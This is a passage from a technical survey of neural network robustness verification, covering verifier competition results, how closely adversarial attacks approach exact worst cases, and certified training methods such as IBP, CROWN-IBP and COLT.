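| VGGNet-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
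| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Networks from certified training | not listed | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

Three programs solved every ACAS Xu instance, including properties on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. Some of that progress comes from faster hardware.

The largest network, VGGNet-16, was one of the easier ones to verify. Some of its properties let only a few pixels change, which leaves most of its ReLUs stable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder, because they contain operations more complicated than ReLUs and the benchmark's designers had already removed the easy images. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. That result is hard to evaluate, because the designers had also removed most images with known adversarial examples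 and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

The 60 instances from certified training are the most relevant to robustness research, since developers trained these networks to be provable. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark and helps to organise the competition, describes exact verification as "a major computational bottleneck" for such networks. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 5%. Kaulen then chose instances of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out, so α,β-CROWN's 22 failures on the benchmark overstate how often it fails on ordinary images. It solved the other 38 instances, Vibecheck solved 33, and no other program solved more than 20. SuperSimple's attack found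 11 counterexamples, and no program found more, so the leaders scored higher because they proved robustness in more instances.

Timeouts can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Of Kaulen's two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255, the narrower has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with timeouts on 6.58% of images, and the wider has 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. If the wider network is robust on every image that timed out, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, which is higher than the narrower network's maximum of 72.62%.

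## How close do attacks come to the true worst case?

A failed attack does not show how much it may have missed. An exact verifier can measure this on networks small enough for it to finish. Some researchers have compared how far an attack's adversarial example and the closest possible one are from the original input. Others have counted the vulnerable images that an attack misses at a fixed radius.

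### Finding the closest adversarial example

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) combined the Carlini–Wagner attack with the exact verifier Reluplex. The attack finds an adversarial example, whose distance from the original image is an upper bound on the critical radius. Reluplex then checks for adversarial examples within half that distance. A proof that there are none raises the lower bound, a counterexample reduces the upper bound, and the search repeats until the bounds are less than 0.001 apart.

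On the two-neuron network with c = 1.5, suppose an attack stops at (0.9, 0), where the margin is −0.3. The search would begin like this:

| Radius checked | Worst-case margin | Answer | Critical radius is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.6 | proved | 0.45 and 0.9 |
| 0.675 | 0.15 | proved | 0.675 and 0.9 |
| 0.7875 | −0.075 | counterexample | 0.675 and 0.7875 |
| 0.73125 | 0.0375 | proved | 0.73125 and 0.7875 |

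The true value is 0.75, so the attack's example was 20% too far away.

Carlini and colleagues used an MNIST network with 24 neurons in each hidden layer, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They chose 10 test images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 90 runs. They repeated these runs on an adversarially trained version of the network and measured distance in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms. The distances below are averages over the runs that finished.

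| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack's distance | Smallest distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum distance on average. In many runs, however, it got stuck in a local minimum, and the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer to the original image than the one it found. Gradient descent found the closest example when started a small step towards it from the original image, but small random steps didn't help much. When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly on that image for other digits too.

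Reluplex timed out on 171 of the 360 runs, so the 12% figure describes only the runs that finished, which were the easier cases. On the ordinary network, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 in the 38 finished runs and 0.063 across all 90, which implies an average of about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. The ℓ1 runs were slower, partly because measuring that distance adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Only six of them finished on the ordinary network, too few to support a conclusion.

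The same method can test a defence. Thirty-five of the ℓ∞ runs finished on both networks, and in these runs adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. Reluplex proved that no closer adversarial example exists, to within the precision of the search, so no future attack can undo this increase. But the distance fell in seven of the 35 runs, by an average of 12.8%. The proof covers 35 pairs of image and target on one pair of tiny networks, so it is only suggestive evidence about adversarial training in general.

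Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, using Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. They tested about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on nine networks per dataset, which took about 45,000 core-hours. For each image, they ran six attacks, added random noise as a seventh method, and kept the closest adversarial example. On average, it was 4.1% farther from the original image than the true closest one on MNIST and 2.2% farther on CIFAR-10. Attack settings that needed less computation, about eight hours on a single machine with a consumer graphics card, did about as well.

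The overestimates were also consistent enough for a simple linear formula to predict the true distance accurately. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because a user could correct for the error. However, they left out cases where the solver failed to find the exact minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Their networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of unmodified images correctly.

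### Counting the images that an attack misses

A small error in an attack's distance estimates can matter a lot at a fixed radius. If an attack overestimates distances by 4%, at ε = 0.1 it misses images whose critical radius is between about 0.096 and 0.1. The number of such images depends on the network.

Tjeng and colleagues counted these misses. They report adversarial error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies somewhere in the ball, including images it misclassifies without any change. The MNIST network from the first section, which has a true robust accuracy of 95.62%, has an exact adversarial error of 4.38%. The first four rows below are for networks with the same architecture, each trained and tested at a different radius.

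| Network | ε | Found by PGD | Found by exact solver | Solver's upper limit | Earlier upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Same | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Same | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Same | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| MNIST convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | none |
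| MNIST fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| MNIST fully connected, certified training with semidefinite bounds | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 34.77% |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional, certified training | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10 residual, certified training | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 78.52% |

In rows where the two solver columns agree, the solver either found an adversarial example for each image or proved the image robust. In every row, it found more adversarial examples than PGD did and proved more images robust than earlier methods had.

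The differences between PGD and the solver look small partly because the totals include images that the network misclassified without any attack. Among images that the network classified correctly but an attacker could make it misclassify, PGD missed 11% at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start to see which adversarial examples it misses. It nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was well inside the ball, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. This makes sense because adversarial examples then fill less of the ball, and fewer starting points are likely to lead to one. They noted that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the ball's boundary, which would make the network look robust to PGD when it isn't robust.

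Rounding may also cause attacks to miss adversarial examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes earlier research that traced part of the overestimate of robustness to floating-point errors in the gradients.

Network size doesn't explain which networks the solver could settle completely. The MNIST convolutional network with certified training and the one with adversarial training both have 4,804 ReLUs. At ε = 0.1, the first had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs and took the solver 3.5 seconds per image, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds. The solver could also ignore a wrong class whenever the bounds showed that another class always scored higher. This eliminated an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong classes on the first network but only 3.1 on the second.

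The network trained with semidefinite bounds has only 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them were unstable, and the solver could not eliminate any classes. The solver took over five minutes per image on average and timed out on 16% of images. When Tjeng and colleagues set to zero the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's, timeouts fell to 3%, and the error on unmodified images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

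### Using attacks to speed up verification

Attacks also save verifiers work. A single counterexample disproves a property, so many verifiers look for one before they attempt a proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV first tests a fixed number of inputs and calculates bounds only if it finds no violation. Another competitor in 2026, Agate, ran an attack and a proof method in parallel. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) repeats a gradient attack with various settings for each property.

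A failed proof can show where to look for a counterexample. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), the verifier runs the real network on the inputs where its relaxation is lowest. For the two-neuron network with c = 1.5, the triangle relaxation reaches its minimum of −1.5 wherever x1 = 1. The real margin is −0.5 at all those points, so the first test finds an adversarial example, whereas PGD started at the centre never moves.

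When a counterexample exists, the order in which a verifier examines cases also affects how quickly the verifier finds it. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks each undecided case by how many splits produced it and how negative its bound is. A negative bound after many splits is more likely to reflect a real counterexample, because each split leaves less room for error in the relaxation. The program favours high-ranking cases but sometimes tries others, much as some game-playing programs choose which moves to explore. On 552 problems, its largest speedups over existing verifiers were 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. Reordering should help less when the property is true, because the verifier has to rule out every case.

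### Branch and bound as an attack

The searches described so far look for counterexamples partly to finish a verification task. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a verifier's components to build an attack, BaB-Attack. It searches combinations of on and off ReLUs instead of moving through the input space. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) had already proposed an attack that optimises over a network's linear regions, each of which corresponds to one such combination.

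This kind of search does not get stuck in the area of the two-neuron network where both ReLUs are off. Branch and bound treats that area as a single case with a margin of 1.5 throughout, so a bound immediately rules it out.

BaB-Attack works in four steps, with the last running in parallel with the middle two:

1. Standard attacks fill a pool with near misses, which are inputs with a small positive margin.
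2. The program splits on several ReLUs at once, calculates bounds for all the resulting cases on a GPU and discards every case with a positive bound. It keeps a limited number of the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits again.
3. In the most promising cases, it fixes the ReLUs that are in the same state in most of the near misses. A mixed-integer solver then searches the much smaller problem that remains.
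4. A second search starts from a near miss and lets the solver change only the ReLUs whose states vary most across the pool.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on images that α,β-CROWN could not prove robust and on which AutoAttack and two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts had failed. They compared it with a mixed-integer solver that searched the whole problem, giving each program an hour per image. Average times exclude runs that timed out.

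| Network | Broken by standard attacks | Undecided images | Broken by solver (average time) | Broken by BaB-Attack (average time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| B, MNIST | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
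| F, CIFAR-10 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 undecided images, and the solver broke 56. Square Attack, the most successful of six other attacks, broke seven. On network B, guided splitting alone broke six images, and adding the search around near misses raised the number to 31.

These are real failures that gradient attacks had missed, but they barely change the networks' overall scores. On network F, empirical robust accuracy fell from 21.07% to 20.81%, while certified accuracy was 9.00%. Most of the images that withstood the gradient attacks but were not certified remain undecided.

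BaB-Attack can take minutes per image, and Zhang and colleagues designed it for networks that verifiers can handle, not for large vision models. No independent replication of these results appears to have been published. Zhang said in a conference presentation, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, that the attack became part of α,β-CROWN.

### Do the results carry over to large networks?

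Some of the best evidence for trusting attacks comes from a CIFAR-10 network that both Tjeng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested. It classifies 6,086 test images correctly. Tjeng and colleagues' PGD attack broke 909 of these, while their exact solver broke 1,070 and left 36 undecided. Zhang and colleagues' stronger set of standard attacks broke 1,071, and α,β-CROWN proved the other 5,015 robust. The stronger attacks therefore found every image that could be broken, so the earlier PGD attack missed some because its search was too weak.

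Marro and Lombardi's results also give some reason for optimism, because the attacks were slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many coordinates. The networks for both datasets were small, so this is weak evidence about scale.

The main counterargument is that exact answers are available mostly for unusual networks. The shared CIFAR-10 network came from certified training, which made it easier to verify. All six networks in the table above came from adversarial training, and up to 12% of the test images are undecided. Because proofs so often fail on adversarially trained networks, their developers depend most on attacks, but the same failures make it hard to measure how much the attacks miss.

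Having few unstable ReLUs does not guarantee that an attack will work well either. In the MNIST network tested at ε = 0.4, on average only 173 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable, so the network was close to linear in each ball. PGD still missed 43% of the vulnerable images.

Researchers can also create a large gap deliberately. For *SoundnessBench*, they trained networks to contain adversarial examples that PGD and AutoAttack don't find. They expect to have to retrain the networks if verifiers adopt a stronger attack, so the examples are hidden only from particular methods. But a defence could also hide adversarial examples from attacks by accident.

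The measurements justify using several strong attacks to estimate the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier with a conventional design. They give much less reason to treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness on a single important input, or for a new kind of defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest first applying a new defence to a small network and measuring the result with an exact verifier. They argue that a defence that doesn't work on large datasets is also likely to fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure even if every attack misses it.

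## Can a network be trained so that its robustness is easy to prove?

A network can be robust without being easy to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) gave a mixed-integer verifier an hour per image to analyse an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. The verifier proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images. Ordinary training does no better. The fast bound in Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017) certified no images on an ordinary MNIST network.

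The main obstacle is unstable ReLUs, which force exact verifiers to split and make relaxations looser. But equally robust networks can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In the two-neuron network, the worst-case margin is c − 2, and intervals give a bound of only c − 4. A network with the margin

m(x) = c − ReLU(2·x1)

also has a worst-case margin of c − 2, and here intervals give exactly c − 2. Training can favour networks like this one if the loss takes account of how easy the proof is.

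### Training for stable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues kept adversarial training and added steps that make exact verification easier. They first penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero, and then removed the small ones. This leaves fewer variables in the verifier's linear programs.

| Training (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | Natural accuracy | Proved robust | Average time per image |
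|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With a penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| With small weights removed too | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| With some ReLUs removed too | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The verifier had an hour per image in the first row and only two minutes in the others.

They then added a penalty for instability. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, the penalty is

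−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative only when the ReLU is unstable. In the two-neuron network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the penalty is about 0.995, close to its maximum of 1. If training moved l and u to 1 and 5, the penalty would be almost −1. Xiao and colleagues calculated l and u with interval arithmetic, which is fast. It can count some stable ReLUs as unstable but never misses an unstable one, so the penalty covers every unstable ReLU.

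This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The verifier proved robustness for 94.33% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1, in about half a second each, and for 80.68% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 45.93% at ε = 2/255 and 20.27% at ε = 8/255.

### The certified loss

The stability penalty makes proofs faster but doesn't measure whether a proof would succeed. Certified training measures this by including a proved bound in the loss.

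Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the correct class's score minus the score of each wrong class. The usual cross-entropy loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

Suppose a verifier proves that each difference mⱼ is at least bⱼ everywhere in the ball. Lowering any difference raises the loss, so replacing every mⱼ with bⱼ gives a value at least as high as the loss at any point in the ball:

worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂) + …)

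The right-hand side is the certified loss. Wong and Kolter proved a general version for losses that depend only on score differences. The certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss because each bⱼ may be loose and because different wrong classes may come closest to winning at different points in the ball.

The two-neuron network has only one wrong class, so only the first reason applies. For c = 2.5 the losses are:

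| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre, where a PGD attack can get stuck | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Exact worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Triangle bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Gradient descent can lower the certified loss by raising the real margin or by changing the weights so that the bound becomes tighter. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue that this makes an upper bound safer to minimise than the lower bound used in adversarial training. Adversarial training can favour networks that merely defeat the attack, because the loss looks too low when the attack misses adversarial examples. Minimising an upper bound tends to steer training away from networks for which the bound is loose, since their loss looks too high.

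### Linear and semidefinite bounds

Wong and Kolter trained networks using their dual version of the triangle bound. All the bound's calculations are differentiable, so standard software can use it in training. Their MNIST network for ε = 0.1 had a natural accuracy of 98.20% and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. Tjeng and colleagues later checked this network with an exact method.

Training with this method took about five hours on one GPU and 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, because it passes a separate example through the network for every input coordinate and every unstable ReLU. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) replaced these examples with a fixed number of random combinations, so the computation grew in proportion to the network's size instead of its square. The random combinations only estimate the bound, which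 is acceptable during training because researchers can calculate the exact bound afterwards. On MNIST, ten random combinations were enough to match the test error of training with the exact bound, and each pass through the training data took less than a minute.

In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation in a different way, by training a second network to set the dual weights for each example. These weights need not be optimal, because any dual weights give a valid bound in their formulation.

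Raghunathan and colleagues worked at the same time as Wong and Kolter but used a semidefinite bound, for networks with one hidden layer. Like CLEVER, their method uses the steepest slope of the margin in the ball, but it proves an upper limit on that slope instead of estimating it from samples. Subtracting ε times the limit from the margin at x gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. The method lets each ReLU's slope be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the input. Finding the steepest combination is still hard, so a semidefinite relaxation bounds the answer. For the two-neuron network, the steepest slope is 2 and the relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The resulting bound of c − 2.41 proves robustness for c = 2.5, which the triangle bound of c − 3 can't do.

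The semidefinite problem depends only on the weights, so a verifier solves it once per pair of classes rather than once per image. Even so, solving it for all pairs took about eight hours on one network with 500 hidden units. For training, Raghunathan and colleagues used a dual version that requires computing only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix for each pair of classes.

| Bound used in training | Dataset and ε | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
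|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite, one hidden layer | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.8% | 65% |
| Dual linear program | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| With random combinations, larger network | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92% | 96.33% |
| With random combinations, small network | MNIST, 0.3 | 85.13% | 56.90% |
| With random combinations, residual network | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% |
| With random combinations, residual network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.67% | 21.78% |

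The first two rows are not a fair comparison of the bounds, because the second network is deeper and has convolutional layers. Raghunathan and colleagues also compared two networks with the same 500-unit design. On the network trained with the semidefinite bound, that bound certified 65% of images and the linear bound certified 1%. On the network trained with the linear bound, the linear bound certified 74% and the semidefinite bound 7%. The two networks kept 85% and 78% accuracy under PGD attack, so neither was fragile. Training had fitted each network to its own bound, so low certified accuracy may mean only that the verifier doesn't suit the network. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, later proposed a tighter bound for deeper ReLU networks, which gave useful guarantees on three networks trained without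 it.

### Training with intervals

In 2018, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev brought abstract interpretation into training with a system called DiffAI. One of its abstract domains, the hybrid zonotope, uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but keeps exact linear formulas for everything else.

Once the ReLUs are stable, a hybrid zonotope gives a tighter bound than plain intervals. In the two-neuron network, adding 2 to the input of each ReLU keeps both on throughout the square, and adding 4 to c compensates for the shift. The margin becomes c − 2·x1, with a minimum of c − 2. A hybrid zonotope gives exactly this bound, while plain intervals still give c − 4. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained networks with this relaxation and reached a certified accuracy of 83.7% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 20.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

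Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that plain intervals could do better than the more elaborate bounds of the time. An IBP bound costs about as much as two forward passes, so they could train larger networks and try many settings. They also made three changes:

- They combined the last layer with the score difference before bounding it. If two class scores are 2y and y, with y between 0 and 1, separate intervals allow a difference as low as −1. The combined formula is just y, which is never below 0.
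- They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the certified loss, starting with only the ordinary loss and ending with equal weights.
- They started with ε = 0 and slowly raised it, which they found necessary for stable training. Raising it beyond the radius used in testing sometimes gave better results.

Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 to 91.95%, from the 80.68% that Xiao and colleagues had achieved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it rose to 32.04%, from 21.78%. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was only 6.13%, but guessing would score 0.1%. They measured these accuracies with an exact solver where possible, so the results don't depend on the interval bound being tight.

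CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines the two kinds of bound. It bounds the hidden layers with intervals, then bounds the output with a single backward pass of CROWN, avoiding the separate backward passes that full CROWN needs for the hidden neurons. During training, the method gradually shifts from this combined bound to plain IBP. Jovanović and colleagues found that without this shift, certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 75.4%, compared with 86.8% for IBP on the same network. The full method, which includes the shift, often beats IBP.

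According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best certified training methods in 2026 still rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), though the newest combine it with attacks.

### Bounds from robust optimisation

Most of these methods bound a network layer by layer, which lets errors build up. In *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) proposed two methods that use tools from operations research to bound the whole network with one formula.

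The simpler one, aRUB, treats each score difference as linear around the input and subtracts ε times its slope. This is fast but doesn't give a proven bound. At the centre of the two-neuron network, the computed slope is zero, so aRUB estimates a worst-case margin of c when the true value is c − 2. In tests on small networks, aRUB's estimated loss was at least as high as PGD's in 95% of cases at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but in only 79% at a radius of 1.

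The other method, RUB, gives a real proof, but only for the ℓ1 norm. It splits the wrong class's lead over the correct class into convex parts, which curve upwards, and concave parts, which curve downwards. It then replaces the concave parts with straight lines that lie above them. The resulting upper bound is convex, so its maximum over the diamond-shaped ℓ1 ball is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough. In the two-neuron network the lead is already convex, so four checks give the exact worst case, c − 2 at (1, 0). An MNIST image needs 1,568 checks, two for each pixel.

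The experiments were broad but used small networks. Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks on 46 tabular datasets and three image datasets. Their main design had three hidden layers of 200 neurons, whereas Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network had 230,000 hidden neurons. RUB processed 65 batches of tabular data per second, compared with 4.5 for adversarial training with PGD. On images it processed only 4.8 per second, compared with 12.2 for Wong and Kolter's method and 473 for ordinary training, because checking so many corners takes a lot of memory.

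RUB did best against large changes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, its accuracy was 55.51% under attacks with an ℓ1 radius of 140, compared with 39.69% for adversarial training and 22.19% for Wong and Kolter's method. Part of the gap comes from the choice of norm, because the other two methods used ℓ∞ changes in training. Against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST at ε = 0.1, aRUB reached 96.95% and adversarial training 96.99%.

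Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, also replaced attacks with optimisation, using linear and second-order cone programs. Their statistical guarantees bound the expected error on new data, given the number of training examples.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

A tighter bound certifies more images on a fixed network, but training with a tighter bound usually doesn't produce a better network. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with each of five relaxations, then certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. Their tightness score summarises how much each relaxation can certify on an ordinary MNIST network across a range of radii, with higher scores for tighter bounds.

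| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

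IBP did best in five of the six tested combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP without the shift was best by 0.7 percentage points.

If one relaxation always certifies at least as much as another, the best network for the looser one is at least as good under the tighter one. A perfect training algorithm would therefore never do worse with the tighter relaxation, so the problem must lie in how gradient descent searches for the weights. Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes.

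One problem is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, depending on which better suits the limits on the ReLU's input. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. When w is just below 0, CROWN uses the flat line and proves that the output is at least 1. When w is just above 0, it switches to the sloping line and the bound drops to about 0, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, so a small training step can suddenly make the loss worse.

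The other is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training shifts the first layer's weights along a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. The slopes in DeepZ and CROWN contain the fraction u/(u − l), and these fractions multiply from layer to layer, so the bounds can become ratios of high-degree polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. The actual degree may be lower, but such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

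The table alone can't separate the effects of these causes from each other or from the effect of tightness. To isolate discontinuity, Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in which they widened IBP's intervals, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that jumps as the limits change but never exceeds the fixed one. The jumping version is therefore tighter. At one setting, the fixed version reached 80.0% on MNIST, while the version with the most jumps reached 57.0%. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, so the benefit of extra tightness can outweigh the harm from mild discontinuity. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

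### The cost in natural accuracy

Certified training often makes networks worse at classifying unmodified images. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's method lowered natural accuracy from 90.64% to 78.27%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best single network that Wong and colleagues trained had a natural accuracy of 28.67%. At the same radius, the most robust network that Croce and Hein tested had a natural accuracy of almost 90% and an accuracy of about 60% under AutoAttack.

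Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the radius is so large that the balls around two images of different classes overlap, because no classifier can be robust at both images. But Croce and Hein's comparison suggests that robustness alone doesn't explain the certified networks' low accuracy at 8/255. Unless AutoAttack missed a very large number of adversarial examples, a network can be far more accurate and far more robust than the certified ones.

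For intervals, a theorem by Maximilian Baader and colleagues counts against another possible explanation, that networks simple enough to certify can't be accurate. As Jovanović and colleagues summarise it, IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Intervals therefore don't rule out an accurate, provable classifier in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find one or that it will be small enough to use.

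Wong and colleagues found more direct evidence that training methods are partly at fault. They observed that the certified loss acts as a strong penalty on the weights, and that many of the network's filters end up as zero. If a training method can use extra capacity, a larger network should do at least as well as a small one. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network with over ten times as many parameters as their small one had a natural accuracy of 19.44% instead of 27.76%, and a certified accuracy of 16.57% instead of 20.75%.

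They tried to recover some of the lost capacity by training a sequence of networks, each on the examples that could not be certified for the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, this raised certified accuracy from 53.89% to 63.59% but lowered natural accuracy from 68.28% to 64.07%.

The effect on natural accuracy also depends on the dataset and radius. On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues' first three changes raised the share of images proved robust from 19% to almost 92% and lowered natural accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point. With RUB on CIFAR-10, Bertsimas and colleagues found that robust training raised natural accuracy from about 46% to about 50%. But they chose the training radius separately for each test, so the network with the best natural accuracy may not be the one that resists large changes to its input.

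Poor tuning also accounts for some of the reported loss of accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found settings for most certified training methods that beat published results on both natural and certified accuracy. Even with the new settings, raising one eventually lowered the other.

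## What is gained by training with attacks and bounds together?

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and tends to produce networks that verifiers can't prove robust. Certified training minimises an upper bound and tends to reduce natural accuracy. A loss between the two bounds might be closer to the true worst-case loss and partly avoid both problems.

Combining attacks and bounds also has a practical motive, because branch and bound can complete many proofs for which an interval bound is too loose. Training therefore only has to produce a network that branch and bound can verify, not one that intervals can prove robust by themselves. This may allow higher natural accuracy.

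### Attacks inside the network

COLT, which Mislav Balunovic and Martin Vechev introduced in 2020, searches for adversarial examples among the values inside a network. In the first stage of training, the attack changes the input, as usual. COLT then freezes the first layer, computes a relaxation of the set of that layer's possible outputs, and attacks within the relaxed set while it trains the remaining layers. Each later stage moves the attack one layer deeper.

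In the two-neuron network, an interval relaxation bounds each ReLU's output between 0 and 2. An attack that searches these ranges finds the point (2, 2), where the margin is c − 4, although no input in the ball produces that pair. Training against such points makes the later layers robust to the relaxation's errors, which a proof also requires.

Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li point out a weakness of this approach in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020). When the relaxation is loose, strong adversarial examples are easy to find well inside it, so training the network to resist them does not tighten the relaxation. COLT therefore needs additional penalties to keep the relaxation small.

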